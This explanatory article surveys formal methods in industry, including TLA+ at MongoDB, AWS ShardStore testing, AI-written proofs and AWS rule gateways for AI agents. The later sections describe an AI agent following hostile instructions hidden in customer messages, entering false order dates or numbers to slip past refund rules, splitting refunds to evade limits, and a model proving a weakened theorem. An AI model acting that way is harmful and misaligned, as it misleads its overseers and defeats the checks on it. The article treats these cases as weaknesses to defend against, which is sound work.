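MongoDB had 423 handwritten tests of this part of the server. The engineers managed to check recordings from only five of them and from one randomized test. Only one of the five passed. They stopped after ten weeks, mainly because they expected the next specification to take nearly as much work as the first.

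Davis (2025), in *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, still considers the method worthwhile. If he started again, he would record network messages, because they are easier to observe than the internal state of a multithreaded program. He would also correct the specification or the code as soon as he found a mismatch between them. He notes that the developers of Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework made the method work on an existing C++ program, though it took them months.

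### Generating tests from a specification

The second experiment generated tests for the code from the specification. Realm Sync, a MongoDB product since discontinued, let people edit data on their phones while offline and merged the changes later. Suppose two phones hold a list containing 1, 2 and 3. One phone changes the third item to 4 while the other deletes the second. When the change to 4 reaches the other phone, the software must apply it to the second item, because that phone's list no longer has a third. Both phones should end up with 1 and 4.

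MongoDB was rewriting the server in Go while the phones kept the old C++ code, and both had to merge changes in exactly the same way. Max Hirschhorn translated the 21 hardest merge rules, about 1,000 lines of C++, into TLA+. The main property he checked was that all users have the same list once they have exchanged all their changes. The model checker crashed when one user swapped two items and another moved one, because the merging never ended. The C++ code had the same bug, which extensive randomized testing had missed. MongoDB decided to drop the swap operation.

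Hirschhorn then wrote a program that turned every path through the model into a C++ test, with three users each making one edit to a list of three items. Without swaps, such a list allows 17 edits: three replacements, four insertions, six moves, three deletions and clearing the whole list. Three users can therefore make 17³ = 4,913 combinations of edits, which is exactly the number of tests he generated. Davis and colleagues compare their coverage with that of the existing tests by counting branches, the alternative routes a program can take at each decision:

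| Kind of test | Number of runs | Branches covered, out of 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 36 | 18 (21%) |
| Random inputs from a fuzzer | About 8 million | 79 (92%) |
| Generated from the specification | 4,913 | 86 (100%) |

The work took one engineer four weeks, half for the specification and half for the test generator. All the generated tests passed on the C++ code, so their main benefit was to check that the new Go server behaved the same way. Full branch coverage doesn't prove that code has no bugs, because a branch may work for one input and fail for another. The main property required only that everyone end up with the same list, so a program that cleared the list after every conflict would have satisfied it. Since Hirschhorn copied the rules from the C++ code, the tests would also enforce any bad rule that met this requirement.

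This method suited Realm Sync because the merging code was small and its result did not depend on timing. But the server can elect a new leader at any moment, so a test would have to force it to follow a chosen path. MongoDB has since used the method on another component with a clear boundary, its storage engine WiredTiger. According to MongoDB's *Towards Model-based Verification of a Key-Value Storage Engine* (2026), a model with two keys and two transactions produced 87,143 tests, which took about 40 minutes to generate and run. Larger models would need many more tests, so researchers are looking for ways to use fewer. *Model-based Testing of Practical Distributed Systems in Actor Model* (2025), for example, presents an algorithm that generates a minimal set of tests covering a whole model.

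### What other companies report

At the Internet Computer, a blockchain platform, one person wrote most of the TLA+ models and went through them with the engineers responsible for the code. In *Yet more code conformance checking*, a post to the TLA+ mailing list, he describes finding several bugs in which a program handles a second request before it has finished the first. One of these bugs affected a token backed by Bitcoin and could potentially have let an attacker steal millions. The team fixed it and checked the corrected model. A couple of weeks later, someone adding a feature accidentally reintroduced a variation of the bug. The modeller had finished his work and did not see the change, but a manual security review caught it at the last minute.

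He then began checking recorded runs, despite MongoDB's experience. His models already resembled the code closely, and he checked each recorded step separately instead of requiring the whole sequence to match, so a mismatch at step four would not stop him from checking step five. This method gives a weaker guarantee, because a test may start from a state that the real system could never reach.

Other published cases are mostly short success stories. In its list of industrial uses of TLA+, Microsoft Research quotes a team that was very confident in its software and wrote a specification only for practice. The checker found a violation, which surprised everyone. The list also includes OpenComRTOS, an operating system. Its developers designed it with TLA+, and had previously made the system that controlled some of the instruments on the Rosetta spacecraft.

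*A Systematic Literature Review on a Decade of Industrial TLA+ Practice* shows how thin this evidence is. A search for publications from 2013 to 2023 returned 290 results. The reviewers removed 29 duplicates and 224 papers that did not meet their criteria, many because they did not describe an industrial case. They scored the remaining 37 on four questions, such as whether the paper discussed drawbacks and the link between the model and the code, and kept 16. Ten of these came from cloud computing. They include accounts from eBay, which found deadlocks, and from Huawei and Alibaba.

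All 16 papers reported benefits, even though the reviewers had favoured papers that discussed drawbacks. Only three described an automatic way to keep the model and the code consistent. The reviewers warn of a bias towards success stories and give no figures for what the projects cost. The cases are also not fully independent of AWS, since seven of the papers cite Newcombe and colleagues' account of TLA+ at Amazon, and Huawei's paper describes it as a key motivation. Chiari (2025) found a similar shortage of evidence for formal methods in general, describing industry's success stories as few and sometimes anecdotal.

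### Random operations and crashes in ShardStore

When AWS built ShardStore, the storage software for S3, it used a method that a smaller company could copy. ShardStore had more than 40,000 lines of Rust and changed often, so Bornholt and colleagues considered a full proof impractical. Instead, they wrote a reference model of each component with the same operations, implemented as simply as possible. For example, the real index keeps its data partly in memory and partly on disk, in a structure designed for speed, while its reference model is an ordinary hash table, which stores values under keys. The reference models totaled 450 lines.

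A test runs the same random sequence of operations on the component and its model and compares the results after each operation. If the keys were completely random, reads would almost always look for data never stored, so the test favours keys it has already used. The sequences also include crashes, in which ShardStore loses some of the data still in memory. After a crash, recent writes may be missing, but every write that ShardStore had reported as safely stored must still be readable.

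One bug the tests found shows why people would struggle to think of such cases. A record ran just past the end of one page of the disk, and a crash destroyed the few bytes on the next page. ShardStore then wrote a new record there. The lost bytes were the end of a random identifier and happened to match the marker at the start of every record, so the clean-up code took the damaged record to be complete, skipped the new one and lost it.

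When a test fails, the tool looks for a shorter sequence of operations that still fails. In one case it reduced 61 operations, including nine crashes, to six operations with one crash. AWS runs tens of millions of random sequences before each release. A separate set of tests varies the order in which parallel threads run, trying every order for small pieces of code and random orders for larger ones.

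These checks stopped 16 issues, of which five concerned ordinary operation, five crashes and six parallel threads. At least two of the 16 were mistakes in the reference models, so even very simple specifications can be wrong.

Two formal-methods experts worked on the project full time for nine months and a third for three months, a total of 21 person-months. That is a lot for a small company, but AWS's engineers could then do most of the maintenance themselves. The experts started writing the models in specialized languages, then switched to Rust after discussing maintenance with the engineers. The engineers also use the reference models in place of real components in their ordinary tests, which gives them a reason to keep the models up to date. None of the engineers had used formal methods before, but Bornholt and colleagues later reported that a third of them had written new models or checks.

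The checks do not cover a full disk, or crashes while several operations run in parallel. In a talk about the project, asatarin (2022) adds that it is hard to judge how much of the system's behaviour random tests cover. Amazon Science's *AWS team wins best-paper award for work on automated reasoning* therefore overstates the approach's benefits when it says they include nearly all those of traditional proofs.

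### Simulating a whole cluster

Some smaller database companies use a similar method, deterministic simulation testing, to test an entire group of servers. FoundationDB used it as a start-up, before Apple bought the company in 2015, and TigerBeetle uses it for a database that records financial transactions. The simulator runs all the servers inside one program, with a simulated clock, network and disks. A single number, the seed, determines every random choice, such as which message arrives late or which server crashes. An engineer can therefore repeat a failure exactly by using the same seed.

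Because the simulator runs the actual code, there is no separate model to go out of date, but it tries only a sample of the possible runs. If a bug required one particular choice out of two at each of 12 steps, it would appear in about one of every 4,096 random runs. With 35 steps, the length of the DynamoDB design bug that TLA+ found, it would appear in about one of every 34 billion. These figures exaggerate the difficulty, because real bugs can often occur in more than one way and simulators can make faults more frequent. Still, a model checker that finishes has tried every order of events in its small model.

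Simulation also works best if programmers plan for it from the start, because any uncontrolled randomness prevents them from repeating a run exactly. The ShardStore team had to watch for this even in Rust's standard hash table, which returns its contents in a different order on each run. The company Antithesis sells a system that controls such randomness from outside the program. Davis describes a project with Antithesis to explore a program's behaviour thoroughly and compare it with a TLA+ specification, which would combine simulation with formal specification.

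### Why few programmers model their designs

Wayne gives two reasons why formal methods remain rare. Proving code correct is technically hard, and he thinks it would be a waste of money for most of the industry. Checking a design is much easier, but programmers don't see the point. They distrust anything that is not code or is not forced to match it, and they think their diagrams and tests are good enough. People who write specifications say the main benefit is a better understanding of the system, but this rarely persuades anyone who has not written one. Wayne also suggests that there are very few TLA+ experts in the world.

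Wayne teaches workshops on TLA+ and Alloy, another specification language, for a living, and he admits that everything he writes about formal methods is at least partly an advertisement. That is a reason to be cautious about his report that some clients saved six-figure sums each year, and about his view that education is the biggest barrier. According to YouTube Summaries' *Formal methods, TLA+ and what AI can't specify* (2026), he was also about to join Antithesis.

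MongoDB's experience suggests that a short course is not enough. *Our MongoDB TLA+ Workshop* (2026) describes a two-day workshop after which only one or two participants took up modelling. Surfing Complexity's *TLA+ is hard to learn* (2018) offers an explanation. Programmers can get used to the unfamiliar symbols, but they struggle to think of a program as a set of permitted changes from one state to another. AI tools now help with the symbols, and MongoDB used them in a second workshop in May 2026. However, *Intro to TLA+ for the LLM Era* notes that engineers must still understand their system and define what "correct" means.

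Projects therefore tend to depend on a few enthusiasts. MongoDB's experiments began when Davis read a 2011 paper and persuaded two colleagues to join him. If an enthusiast moves on, the model may quickly go out of date, as it did at the Internet Computer. ShardStore avoided this because ordinary engineers took over the models, but AWS first had to pay for nearly two years of experts' time.

Even a model that nobody compares with the code can save work when something goes wrong. *What if the spec doesn't match the code?* explains that engineers who have checked a design can look for a coding mistake or a false assumption instead of suspecting the design. It also mentions a team that estimated that one design flaw meant a year of rework. If so, two or four weeks of modelling would save time on average even if only one project in ten had such a flaw.

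Many projects have no such risk. Wayne advises against detailed specifications for prototypes, numerical software, code that mostly moves data around, and programs whose errors are obvious and easy to fix. Companies that cannot tolerate any serious bug need proofs about their code in addition to specifications. Wayne concludes in his newsletter, Computer Things, that his ideal clients should be afraid of bugs but not too afraid.

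## When AI models write the code and the proofs

Small teams have mostly checked only their designs, because proofs about code take too much of scarce experts' time. AI models can now write many of these proofs, which reduces the need for two of the conditions behind AWS's success, the scale that justifies the effort of a proof and the specialists who write it. AI models help less with a third condition, because someone still has to decide what the proof should establish.

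AI could greatly reduce the cost of proofs. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that every transaction a blockchain accepts can at least pay its own fees. The proof took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025, and the company would not be surprised if AI agents could now do more than 95% of the work. This is a guess, but in the earlier example of a faster encryption routine, a proof that cost 95% less would cut the break-even computing bill from $315,000 a year to $15,750. Upkeep should cost less too, since a model can repair a proof after a code change much as it wrote the first version.

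### How a model and a proof checker work together

Suppose a function returns the middle entry of a list. It reads the entry at position n/2, rounded down, where n is the length of the list and positions start at 0. The read is safe only if this position is less than n, so the theorem in Lean is:

```
theorem middle_safe (n : Nat) : n / 2 < n
```

`Nat` means that n is a whole number, possibly 0. The model and the proof assistant then work in a loop:

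1. The model writes a proof.
2. Lean checks every step. If one fails, it returns an error message with the statement it could not confirm.
3. The model uses the message to write another proof.

Here every attempt will fail, because an empty list has n = 0, and 0 is not less than 0. The failures point to a real bug. If the model changes the function so that it never tries to read from an empty list, the theorem has to cover only lists with at least one entry:

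```
theorem middle_safe (n : Nat) (h : n > 0) : n / 2 < n
```

Lean can now confirm a proof written by a language model. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models because if a model invents nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

There is no such safeguard against a wrong theorem. The model could have added the condition n > 0 without changing the function. Lean would accept the same proof, because the theorem is true, but the program would still fail on an empty list. A proof assistant can establish that a proof supports a theorem, but not that the theorem is the one people need.

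*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from the FaithformBench benchmark. An AI system had to translate into Lean the deliberately false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The system declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

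Proof checkers can have faults, as the Everest team found with F*. According to Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, people who discuss a new Lean proof now consider whether a model could have exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Software around the proof can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how feeding random inputs to a verified version of zlib, a compression library, exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the code that supports Lean programs while they run. The proof had not covered the runtime. However, a model can get a misleading result much more easily by proving the wrong theorem than by breaking the kernel.

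### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and Theorem, a formal-methods company, reported a large trial of this approach. The trial used 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously testing open-source software with unusual and random inputs. Developers had already written small test programs for these libraries. Each program receives a string of bytes, passes it to part of the library and checks for a failure. The trial covered 239 of these programs.

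A fuzz test tries one input after another. The corresponding theorem is that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their code, for instance that a total never becomes negative). The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

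EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. The theorems concern compiled programs for RISC-V, a type of processor, instead of source code. This means nobody has to trust a compiler, as AWS must for its Nitro Isolation Engine, or write a mathematical description of each programming language.

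The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article in Russian. The proof for a program of 18,000 instructions takes about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. This one proof is nearly twice as long as AWS's models and proofs for the whole Nitro Isolation Engine. Length is a poor measure of difficulty here, since nothing requires a model to keep its proofs short, but no team would have written this much by hand to show that existing libraries do not crash.

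Some of the theorems were false at first because the libraries had bugs. According to OpenNET, Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in libexpat, an XML parsing library, that let certain inputs overflow a block of memory. These bugs are strong evidence that the proofs add something to fuzz testing, because OSS-Fuzz had already been testing the same libraries. They do not show that proof was the most efficient way to find them, and models have also become very good at finding bugs without proofs.

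### The conditions on the guarantee

A library on this list can still fail in ordinary use. The guarantee has these limits:

- It covers only the code that the chosen entry points can reach.
- The input must be smaller than 64 MB.
- The program runs as a single thread, so the proof excludes races between threads.
- The program is statically linked, which means that the compiled file contains all the library code it needs. Many real programs load libraries when they start.
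- The program has a fixed amount of memory.
- The descriptions of RISC-V and Linux must match the real processor and operating system, and the hardware must work properly.
- Where Claude had to patch a library, the theorem holds for the patched version, which users may not have installed.

Most laptops, servers and phones don't use RISC-V processors. The same library compiled for another kind of processor is a different program, so the theorem does not apply to it. A new version of the compiler could also produce different instructions and require a new proof.

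Other groups have begun to close this gap. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the processor family in most PCs. Zellic, a security firm far smaller than AWS, combined AI models with guidance from experts. This suggests that smaller organizations can now do such work if they have the experts.

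Outsiders can check part of Anthropic's result. The company published the proofs for programs that needed no changes, the specifications it could not prove, and the components that readers must trust. *Pre-QED* (2026), by researchers with public funding from Singapore, already cites the published proofs. It deals with environment specifications, the descriptions of a program's surroundings that such proofs depend on.

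### What "no crash" leaves out

The theorem needed almost no specification because nobody wants a library to crash. The lack of specification also limits the theorem's value. A program that ignored its input and exited immediately would satisfy it. So would a calendar library that put every meeting on the wrong day, unless one of the tests contained an assertion about dates.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers the remaining errors, called logic bugs. These break implicit rules about how the software should work and rarely trigger the failures that automatic tools detect. The researchers tested four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. None of these methods guarantees correctness, because a rule must be made explicit before anyone can prove that a program follows it.

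Assertions are one way to make rules explicit. If a test compresses a file, decompresses it and asserts that the result equals the original, the theorem covers the correctness of that round trip as well as the absence of crashes. An organization with good tests has therefore already written some of its specification.

The project went further where a standard or an older program could serve as the specification. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published description of the format, and that it generated an interpreter for part of Python with a proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of the language. The team compared this interpreter with CPython, the usual one, on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and known special cases explained all the differences. AWS had tested the specification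 of its authorization engine in much the same way.

A Google DeepMind project shows how much specification a richer theorem needs. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the verification of parts of the library behind Signal, an encrypted messaging app. One of the properties proved was forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys still cannot read yesterday's messages. AI agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean, and the checker accepted them only against a specification that people had approved. Readers must still trust about 26,000 lines of specification and processor description. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while the agents that wrote the proofs worked autonomously, as one would expect if proofs have become the easier part.

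### Project C2 finds bugs

AWS has also combined AI models with automated reasoning to find bugs. Its Project C2 found more than 800 in 22 widely used open-source projects, and AWS shared fixes with the maintainers. Brooker reports that the bugs include race conditions and other faults in code that runs in parallel. Such bugs tend to be in the code that handles errors and failures, which seldom runs but matters a great deal when it does. AWS is also using the technique on its own services, including DynamoDB.

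These bugs are hard to find because they appear only when events happen in a rare order. In one round of Paxos, a protocol for getting machines to agree on a value, three machines can process their messages in over 90,000 different orders, even if no messages are lost. Brooker argues that neither people nor the best AI models can consider all of these orders without mathematical tools such as Lean. AWS is offering the technique to selected customers, so it has a commercial interest in this claim.

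Like Meta's Infer, Project C2 finds bugs without showing how many remain. Anthropic's project also found bugs, but each finished proof established that no bugs of that kind remained under the stated conditions.

Bug-finding may be the more useful service for most companies, since they do not have to settle a full specification first. Tolmach and Klaus describe how an Anthropic engineer used a few short prompts to have Claude formalize one of the company's software tools, which led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions. They consider the bugs real and the method excellent for finding them, but say it does not show whether the code is correct.

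### Jane Street changes its mind

In 2026, the trading firm Jane Street decided to build a formal methods team. It had declined to use formal methods for 25 years, apart from a few special cases such as hardware design, because it thought they cost too much. It regarded the verification of seL4 as a profound achievement that made sense for a security-critical kernel, but not for even the most critical software at a trading firm.

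Jane Street gives reasons on both sides of the break-even condition. Models reduce the effort that formal methods require because they supply technical knowledge that most programmers lack. A programmer may know why a system works but not how to express the argument in a form a proof assistant accepts, and a model can do much of that translation.

The benefits have grown because models write so much code. The firm finds that models are good at reaching their immediate goal but tend to write overly complicated programs with odd bugs, which sometimes break rules the rest of the codebase relies on. People then spend a lot of time reviewing the code. A proof could replace part of that review. It would also give the model better feedback while it works, because a failed proof shows that something is wrong even if no test triggers the problem.

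Jane Street has seen a milder version of this with types, which tell a compiler what kind of data each part of a program handles. A suitable type system can rule out every data race in ordinary code, while tests show only that none occurred in the runs tested. The firm reports that AI agents benefit greatly from such guarantees.

Few companies could copy the plan exactly. Jane Street controls OxCaml, its own version of the programming language it uses, so it can change the language to make proofs easier. Its programmers are also unusually keen on such tools, and some complain when promised type-system features arrive late. By contrast, some companies turned Galois away because they had learned to live with their bugs. Jane Street was still interviewing candidates when it announced the change, so its decision is evidence only of what it expects from formal methods. Jane Street also says that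 models still need human help with complex proofs.

### Does the difficulty move to the specification?

People who work on verification disagree about how widely it will spread as proofs become easier to produce. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* makes the optimistic case. Mozilla had just used AI models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in a month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers can use similar models and need only one bug that the defenders missed. Galois concludes that defenders should prove whole classes of attack impossible, and that AI can make this practical by automating the hardest part. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, adds that programmers no longer fully understand the code they ship when an agent wrote it, so they need another reason to trust it.

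Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the verification company Runtime Verification, reply that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modeling. Their example is a queue that several threads share. Before anyone can prove it correct, somebody has to choose the property: that it never corrupts memory, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that no thread can block the others forever. They must also decide whether the computer can run out of memory and which operations nothing can interrupt. Mike Dodds of Galois had predicted much the same. (His employer evidently has room for both views.)

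Keles worries about who will check the definitions. Anyone can confirm a bug report by running the program, but confirming a claim of verification requires understanding the theorem and the model behind it. With seL4 or the compiler CompCert, years of review and the researchers' reputations gave people reason to think the theorems were worth proving, though even those systems had bugs. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, far more than the same small community can review.

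*VeriContest* (2026) tested whether models can write the specifications as well. It took programming-competition problems and asked models for either a program or a formal specification from the same English description. The table gives the share of problems each model solved on the first attempt.

| Model | Program | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 57.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4% | 27.2% |
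| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 22.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 82.5% | 0.4% |

*Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports a very different result on another benchmark, where Claude produced arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems. Claude worked as an agent, which probably helped, and "arguably valid" is a looser standard. Both results date from May 2026, and newer models are likely to do better. Both also concern small problems with clear descriptions, which Galois's clients could not supply for their systems.

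A model can also make a specification easier to prove by copying the program. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports a test in which three models wrote specifications for 500 correct programs. An automatic verifier could prove 341 of the 1,500 results when the models saw only the code, but 139 when they saw the written requirement and only the first line of the function. Copying did no harm in this comparison because the programs were correct. But if a shop promises free delivery on orders of $50 or more and its code gives it only above $50, a specification derived from the code would repeat the mistake, and the proof would succeed. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) therefore measures separately whether a verifier accepts a program and whether the specification means what people intended.

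The same problem affects models of a design. Tolmach and Klaus report that when researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ specification of etcd, a program that keeps copies of data on several machines, it returned more or less the one from the research paper on Raft, the protocol etcd uses. The specification passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Specifications written by leading AI models scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the code. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into a specification by fixed rules, or running the specification and the program on the same inputs to compare them.

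Anthropic's project partly supports each side. It shows that a team can prove one valuable property of many existing programs even when those programs have no specification. None of the 123 libraries needed a theorem about its purpose, just as Microsoft's driver rules had applied to both printers and network cards. The processor and operating-system descriptions were hard to write, but the team could use them for all 239 entry points. This method spreads the work of writing such descriptions over many programs, so an organization without a large fleet can benefit too.

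But the project avoided the bottleneck instead of removing it. The team chose a property that everyone agrees on and used tests that other developers had already written. The result fits Dodds's argument, which already allowed for proofs of such partial properties. The evidence so far for the claim that verification is now open to everyone comes from people who were already good at it. Theorem specializes in formal methods, and co-author Dino Distefano had helped describe Meta's analysis tools years before.

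The most promising candidates for verification are probably small, widely used libraries. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests choosing codebases under 200,000 lines, with a concrete plan for getting the verified version adopted. Even if a proof costs very little, it prevents more harm in a library that millions of programs contain than in one that few use.

Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the property, the program and everything the proof assumes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) illustrates why. Its introduction says "we need ways to prove that code is free of bugs" and that formal verification could provide this guarantee. The proofs cover crashes, memory errors and failed assertions at 239 entry points, which is much less than the introduction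 suggests.

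## Checking the actions of AI agents against formal rules

A shop that uses an AI agent for customer service cannot prove in advance that the agent will make good decisions, but it can control which of them take effect. An AI model only produces text, and a separate program has to run any tool that the text requests. AWS sells several products that leave the model unverified and check each request, known as a tool call, against rules written in logic. (Proofs about the model's own behaviour are a separate and much harder problem.)

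AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises companies to treat the model as an untrusted actor, because it can invent harmful actions or follow hostile instructions hidden in a customer's message. The usual precautions have drawbacks. Hostile instructions can override the rules in a model's prompt, a fixed sequence of steps removes most of the reason for using an agent, and people who must approve every step get tired and stop paying attention.

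### A refund rule in Cedar

Suppose the shop wants its agent to grant refunds of up to $500, but only on the customer's own orders. It could write the rule in Cedar, AWS's language for access rules. Branscombe (2026), in *Cedar*, describes it as both a language and a formally verified engine that developers can build into their own applications. AWS has donated it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, so other companies can use it too. The rule might look like this:

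```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ProcessRefund",
  resource
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("customer_id") &&
  principal.getTag("customer_id") == context.input.customerId &&
  context.input.refundAmount <= 500
};
```

The principal is the customer who has signed in, and the `input` values are the details in the agent's tool call. A gateway between the agent and its tools evaluates the rule for every call. As with AWS's access policies, the gateway blocks anything that no rule permits, a prohibition overrides any permission, and a solver can analyse the rules as formulas. A solver searching for a call that this rule permits with an amount above 500 will find none.

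With customer 17 signed in, the gateway would make these decisions:

| Agent's call | Circumstances | Gateway | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 for customer 17 | A lamp arrived broken | Allows it | Refund |
| $80 for customer 17 | The lamp works and the customer is lying | Allows it | No refund |
| $620 for customer 17 | A desk never arrived | Blocks it | Refund, perhaps by an employee |
| $80 for customer 42 | The agent has mixed up two customers | Blocks it | No refund |
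| $500, then $120, for customer 17 | The agent splits the refund for the desk | Allows both | Depends on the purpose of the limit |

If every refund has to pass through a working gateway, the $620 refund and the refund for customer 42 cannot happen, no matter what mistakes the model makes or who tricks it. But the rule contains nothing about broken lamps, so the gateway cannot check whether the shop owes a refund.

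The rule does not fully enforce the words "own orders" either. The signed-in customer's number comes from a signed login token that the model cannot alter, but the model supplies the customer number in the call. If customer 17 is signed in, the model could enter 17 correctly but add the number of an order that belongs to customer 42. The refund tool therefore has to look up who owns the order and refuse the refund if the owner is a different customer. That check is ordinary code, which the analysis of the Cedar rule does not cover.

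One of AWS's example rules has the same weakness. It forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old, and AWS writes that the gateway will always deny them. But the rule takes the order date from the tool call. If the model enters a recent date for an old order, the rule will allow the refund unless something else checks the date.

### How Greenlight drafts and enforces rules

Most companies keep their rules in handbooks and in employees' heads. AWS Greenlight, which the company released as a preview in December 2026, helps turn them into logic. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes how it works:

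1. The agent starts with no access to tools or network destinations. A team decides which connections to allow and which materials Greenlight should read, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls.
2. A language model drafts rules from these materials.
3. Automated reasoning looks for rules that conflict and for ways the agent could reach something outside its approved access.
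4. The team sees which scenarios and which recorded calls a proposed rule would block, then approves or rejects it.
5. Greenlight installs the approved rules in a gateway or a sandbox outside the agent, where the agent cannot change them. Each tool call is then either allowed or blocked.
6. Greenlight later proposes changes based on what the agent has been doing, and people approve those too.

Examples from AWS's earlier service for Cedar rules show the kind of mistake the third step can catch. In one, a rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, while another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. The prohibition wins, so gold customers get no refunds at all. In another example, a shop excludes limited-edition products from a bulk discount, then adds a condition so that the exclusion applies only to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition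 items now gets the discount, so the analysis reports the new version as more permissive, even though adding a condition looks stricter.

These checks cannot detect a rule that is wrong but consistent with the others. If the language model wrote $5,000 instead of $500, the rule would not contradict any other rule. The recorded calls might not reveal the mistake either, because if no past refund exceeded $500, neither limit would block any of them. The shop would then depend on an employee noticing the extra zero.

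In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson points out that AWS already had a gateway of this kind and that Microsoft released an open-source toolkit with the same function in April. He thinks Greenlight's main additions concern sequences of calls. Before the rules take effect, a solver searches every order in which the agent could use its tools for one that breaks a rule. It can therefore find permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, such as reading customer records and sending email. Rules can also depend on what has already happened during a task, so the shop could limit the total refund and stop the agent from avoiding the limit by splitting the refund into smaller payments. But if the agent can start a new task for the second payment, the shop may need to track the total outside the task.

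Dickson praises AWS for documenting the assumptions behind these results. Greenlight's analysis assumes that a tool's reports are true, so the proof does not cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value does not apply to another spelling. Some questions get no definite answer. The permission check covers only the gateway that the customer names, so it does not rule out another route from the agent to a tool.

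### Automated Reasoning checks and the 99% figure

An agent can also do harm without calling a tool, for instance by telling a customer something false. AWS has a related product for this, Automated Reasoning checks, which became generally available in August 2025. Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026), in *Prove It, Part 2*, explain it with a mortgage lender whose policy requires a down payment of at least 20% for a conventional mortgage. A chatbot tells a customer that $30,000 is enough for a conventional mortgage on a $350,000 house. The check has two stages:

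1. Language models translate the answer into values for the policy's variables: a down payment of 30,000, a price of 350,000 and a conventional mortgage.
2. An SMT solver compares these values with the policy. The down payment is 8.57% of the price, so the answer is invalid.

The solver proves its result, but the translation it relies on can be wrong. AWS therefore has several language models translate the same text and gives a verdict only if their versions mean the same thing. Otherwise it returns "ambiguous" with two possible readings. This should remove many random errors, though models trained on similar text may make the same mistake. The product only reports its findings, so the customer's software has to decide whether to block or rewrite an answer.

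AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) advertises the 99% figure in its title. A later post, AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, limits the figure to unambiguous translations. Buliani and colleagues explain that AWS measured it on a set of questions from Carnegie Mellon University whose answers depend on conditions, and that more than 99% of the answers the system marked as valid were valid.

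That result is useful but narrower than "99% accuracy" suggests. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right, and the system marks 300 as valid, of which 297 are right. Its "valid" verdicts are 99% accurate, but it has failed to confirm 303 of the 600 correct answers. The figure also does not measure how often "invalid" verdicts are right, or how well the system would do with a company's own documents. Even at 99%, up to 1,000 of every 100,000 answers marked valid could be wrong.

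Small companies can afford to rent the solver, so they don't need AWS's scale to use it. Buliani and colleagues calculate that checking 100,000 short answers a month against one policy costs $13.60, while human reviewers at $40 an hour would cost $80,000. The comparison leaves out the work of writing and testing the policy, and reviewers would also notice mistakes that the policy doesn't mention.

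### A thousand steps with a 0.1% error rate

Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, used some arithmetic to explain why customers need Greenlight. According to Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, he said that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 loops gives "about a 35% success rate". The calculation is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368

so the chance of no error is about 37%. Garman's figure is slightly low, but his point stands if the assumptions hold.

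The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong and that errors are independent. Agents' errors probably are not independent, because an agent that misreads a request early on may act on the misreading many times. The same average error rate can then produce different success rates. If errors come in runs of ten, and each step has a 0.01% chance of starting a run, the average is still about one error per 1,000 steps, but about 90% of tasks contain no error. In the extreme case, where one task in 1,000 goes wrong at every step and the rest are perfect, 99.9% of tasks succeed. Garman also counted any error as a failure, whereas an agent may notice a mistake and correct it. The 0.1% was an illustration, not a measurement of any agent.

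A rule checker can remove only the errors that break a rule. If the agent tries to refund $5,000 instead of $50, the gateway blocks the call and the agent can try again. If it refunds $80 instead of $50, the call goes through. The table keeps Garman's assumptions and supposes that the agent recovers whenever the gateway blocks a call:

| Share of errors that break a rule | Errors left per step | Chance of no error in 1,000 steps |
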